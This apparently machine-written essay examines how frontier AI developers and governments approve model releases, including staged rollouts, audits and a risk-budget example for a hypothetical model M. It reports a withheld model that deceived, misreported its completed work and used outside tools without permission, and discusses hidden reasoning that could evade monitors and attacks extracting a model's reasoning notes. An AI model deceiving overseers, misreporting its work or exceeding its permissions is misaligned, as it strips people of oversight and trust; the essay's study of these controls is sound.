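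Some of the detailed rules are stricter than this wording suggests. OpenAI treats the ability its testers draw out of a model as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. To judge how much a model helps beginners make biological or chemical weapons, it compares that help with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't rise with each release. These rules help determine which safeguards a model needs, but not how reliable the safeguards have to be.

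OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, check that overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and keep its own safeguards more protective. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a newer standard for training from OpenAI (September 2026), argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover only that kind of training, not internal use or release. The Indian Express reports that they recommend blocking thresholds based on whether models recognise tests, and storing transcripts so that nobody can edit them later.

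According to thezvi, the guidelines also ask for recorded dissents, in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong, and for approval from three senior people. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the approvers don't all come from one level of management. This seems right, since three executives who read the same file and want the same product may overlook the same problems.

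In November, OpenAI described how it reviews models at each stage from research to release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, the company now requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and accepts slower releases in return for greater confidence, though the report does not specify how much greater.

### A model that OpenAI withheld

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained why in a *Wall Street Journal* interview that thezvi quotes. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and was not always honest about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

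The refusal makes OpenAI's approvals somewhat more informative, because it shows that the process can stop a model. But the tests had found the faults in that case, whereas M's signer is mainly worried about faults that tests miss. Comparing a model with its predecessor also can't reveal a danger that both share.

OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for the decision. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A harder test of the process would be a model that customers love but that has a 1% chance of helping someone build a weapon.

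OpenAI hoped to train new models from the same base. By November it had a GPT-6.2 Astra, which appears in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic used to tie its safeguards to fixed safety levels. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, replaced those levels with a requirement for analysis and arguments that make a strong case for safety. Anthropic acknowledges that this requirement is flexible and that people will disagree about what counts as strong.

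The evidence goes into Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company also has to describe what has changed when it releases a new model, or within 30 days of realising that an internal model calls for an update. thezvi points out that the interval between reports is long when new models arrive every two months. He also objects that the policy sets no condition that a model must meet before release, although several of the company's leaders can veto big advances.

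Outside review is required only in some cases, and Anthropic promises to "work towards a practice" of seeking it more widely. thezvi suspects the reviews will come too late to affect a release. A late review can still lead the company to withdraw a model or correct its next report, but the person signing off on M couldn't use it in her decision.

Anthropic has also rated risks in words. In its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, it called the risk "very low but not negligible". M's signer couldn't tell from that description whether a risk was below her limit.

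Google DeepMind's framework, updated in September 2025, uses similar language. Before releasing a model that has reached one of the framework's danger levels, the company reviews a safety case meant to show that the risks have been reduced to manageable levels.

### Governments

The European code leaves much of the decision about acceptable risk to the developer. Each developer defines its own tiers of risk, adds a safety margin, and may go ahead only if it finds the result acceptable. Two developers could therefore both follow the code while accepting very different levels of risk.

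The code has more effect on what a company must write down. Under its governance framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Every six months it decides whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. The second exception could matter when releases are frequent, because customers may keep using the older model.

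Semafor reports that developers are to submit their most powerful models to the American government for examination 30 days before release, and that the White House does not plan to publish the details of its framework for judging cyber risk. Critics object that nobody would accept secret tests for medicines or cars. Semafor's columnist partly defends the secrecy, arguing that there is no settled method to hide yet and that the government may learn things about attack and defence that it has good reason to keep private.

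The review has already affected releases. After an executive order on supposedly voluntary testing, the administration revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's latest model at the time, because of security fears, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. The essay is by a former White House staffer and carries a disclaimer about OpenAI's views. The administration also appeared to have restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies. According to the essay, nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to show.

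The Department of Commerce reportedly approved GPT-5.6 in July, and Anthropic released a successor to Fable in September, so the essay's prediction that the government would keep refusing approval until it had a safety standard looks too pessimistic. But an approval is hard to use as evidence when its criteria are unknown. If M were approved, the signer would need to know how often the reviewers pass unsafe models, and nobody outside the government has any basis for estimating that. At most, she could take the approval as a sign that the reviewers had found nothing they considered intolerable.

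### Outside assessors

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the organisations get access to unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible. For example, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests.

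Apollo's assignment most resembles a safety case. A team of six will spend four months assessing four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If they did, the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

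The fourth claim supports the third. If models could hide their reasoning, finding no attempts would be weak evidence that there were none. Hidden reasoning could also make the tests behind the second claim unreliable, so the four claims are not independent.

Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

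*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which range from an audit over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to mislead the auditors. The levels grade the audit, not the model, so a thorough audit could conclude that a model is unsafe. A favourable report should be more informative at a higher level, but the signer would still have to estimate the audit's false-pass rate because the levels don't specify one.

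Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body, with the working title Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to thezvi. It could give all three companies one definition of acceptable risk. They would also have a large part in writing the standard their own models must meet.

### Approving a model in stages

All of these standards would let a signer approve a model for limited use and decide about other uses later, so moderate confidence can be enough.

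Suppose M's signer counts the red team's exercise only once, so that after M passes the evaluation pipeline she puts the odds that the safety claim is true at 60 to 1. If 1 false claim in 50 leads to an attack in a year of full use, the risk is about 3.3 in 10,000. That is more than three times her limit, so she should refuse a full release.

She could instead give a tenth of the intended users access to M for three months. If risk is proportional to the number of users and the time, this first stage carries a fortieth of the risk of a year's full release, or about 0.08 in 10,000. Suppose monitoring has an 80% chance of revealing a real gap during this stage, and she withdraws M if it does. Only a fifth of unsafe models then reach full release, which adds about 0.5 in 10,000 over the remaining nine months. The total is about 0.6 in 10,000, which is within the limit.

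The plan stays within the limit only if monitoring reveals at least 63% of real gaps. If it reveals only half, the total risk is about 1.3 in 10,000. If the signer picks only trusted customers as early users, the first stage is safer, but probably none of them will look for a way around M's filters, so three months without incident is weak evidence about what attackers will find.

There is also a case for releasing models early, because developers learn from it. The Hyperdimensional essay argues that nobody can work out good safeguards by thought alone. Anthropic released Fable with very restrictive safeguards, and large-scale use would have shown the company which ones it could safely relax. The essay also notes that developers recover much of their training costs in the first few months after release. That gives them a strong reason to keep a model on sale just when the evidence from the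 first stage arrives. M's signer should therefore settle the conditions for withdrawal before M goes on sale.

When an approval expires, M goes out of use until someone signs again, whereas an approval with no expiry date leaves M in use until someone decides to withdraw it. OpenAI's six-monthly check is weaker than an expiry date because the approval continues unless the company finds a reason to reconsider. Expiry by itself doesn't make M safer, because a six-month approval carries about half the yearly risk and renewing it on the same evidence adds the other half.

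Monitoring helps only if someone acts on it quickly. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a "control room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so it works even if a research team never built an off switch. But the 35 seconds don't include the time staff take to decide whether to give the order, and before the Hugging Face breach, staff received an alert and let the evaluation continue.

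### When withdrawal is too late

Staged approval assumes that the developer can withdraw the model, which is impossible once it has published the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run M indefinitely without its filters or monitoring. The signer would therefore need full confidence on the first day that M won't enable an attack even without safeguards, which is a much stronger claim. thezvi thinks models with published weights presumably can't meet Anthropic's standard on biological weapons. A less capable model might still qualify if it can't give dangerous help even without safeguards.

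Stealing a model's weights can have the same effect as publishing them. Someone can also copy some of a model's abilities without the weights, by training a second model on its answers (distillation). The copy may lack the original's safeguards, and withdrawing the original doesn't affect it. The hidden notes that a model writes while working on a problem are especially useful for distillation. In an internal test described by OpenAI, automated attackers extracted these notes 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra, which had newer safeguards. That is a big improvement, but the rates cover only the attacks in that test and don't give the probability that someone will copy the model.

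Even if nobody copies M, withdrawing it can't undo a harm that has already happened. OpenAI's framework prioritises a risk only if, among other things, the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", so withdrawal would come too late for the risks it prioritises. A staged release can still limit how many people have the chance to cause such a harm, and M's figures already assume that limit.

### The proposals of 30 November

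Two companies published proposals for stricter approval on the same day. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that the risks can never be zero but thinks the right choices can make them "very small".

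His proposal would move the decision partly outside the company. Public agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. The law could block training or use of a model when its abilities pass certain limits and its safeguards have not kept up. Developers would remain liable for harm even if they had followed every rule, so an approval would not protect M's developer from a lawsuit.

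Amodei's proposed speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successor. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, Gupta reports that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a reactor. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, the same amount of time M's red team had.

Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied, by its own judgment, with its progress by January.

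Critics disagree about what is missing. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, has proposed outlawing AI too powerful for humans to control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's earlier essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Legal powers to block a model would partly address Karpf's concern, provided that the people who hold them don't depend on the companies for evidence.

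OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people. InfoCom reports that a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient each time its models were about to pass a set level of ability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Developers can calculate perplexity before they know what a model can do for an attacker. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures. Even a perfect measure would determine only when a company must demonstrate its safeguards, and "sufficient"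 would still need a definition.

### For and against flexible wording

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is a good argument for flexible standards. In 2025, the Preparedness Framework tracked three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Dishonesty about completed work and a habit of exceeding instructions fall outside all three, so a company that checked only its listed thresholds could have released the model.

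Detailed rules can also go out of date. The Hyperdimensional essay, apparently written in June, warned that a government standard issued the next day might be irrelevant by September.

The argument against flexibility is that it lets the company decide what counts as a good enough argument after it has seen the results. thezvi says that, for outsiders, the point of Anthropic's old levels was to constrain the company. If a promise later became hard to keep, Anthropic would have had to keep it anyway or admit that it hadn't. A company that only has to convince itself can always do so if the release matters enough. He has some sympathy for the view that nobody yet knows where all the red lines should be, but thinks it a bad sign if a company can't name any.

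Vague wording can also hide large disagreements. Two approvers might both write that M's developer has "sufficiently minimized" the risk, when one has 90% confidence in the safety claim and the other has 99.99%. Readers of their reports would not know that the first approver was accepting a thousand times as much risk as the second.

The best arguments for flexibility concern what evidence the approver should consider. A new model may have a kind of fault that nobody has tested for, so a fixed list of tests will sometimes be wrong. But the probability of mass killing that society will tolerate doesn't change because a model fails in a new way. A standard could therefore state the maximum risk and still let the approver weigh any evidence. She would have to write down her estimate of the risk, and someone outside the company would need to see how she arrived at it.
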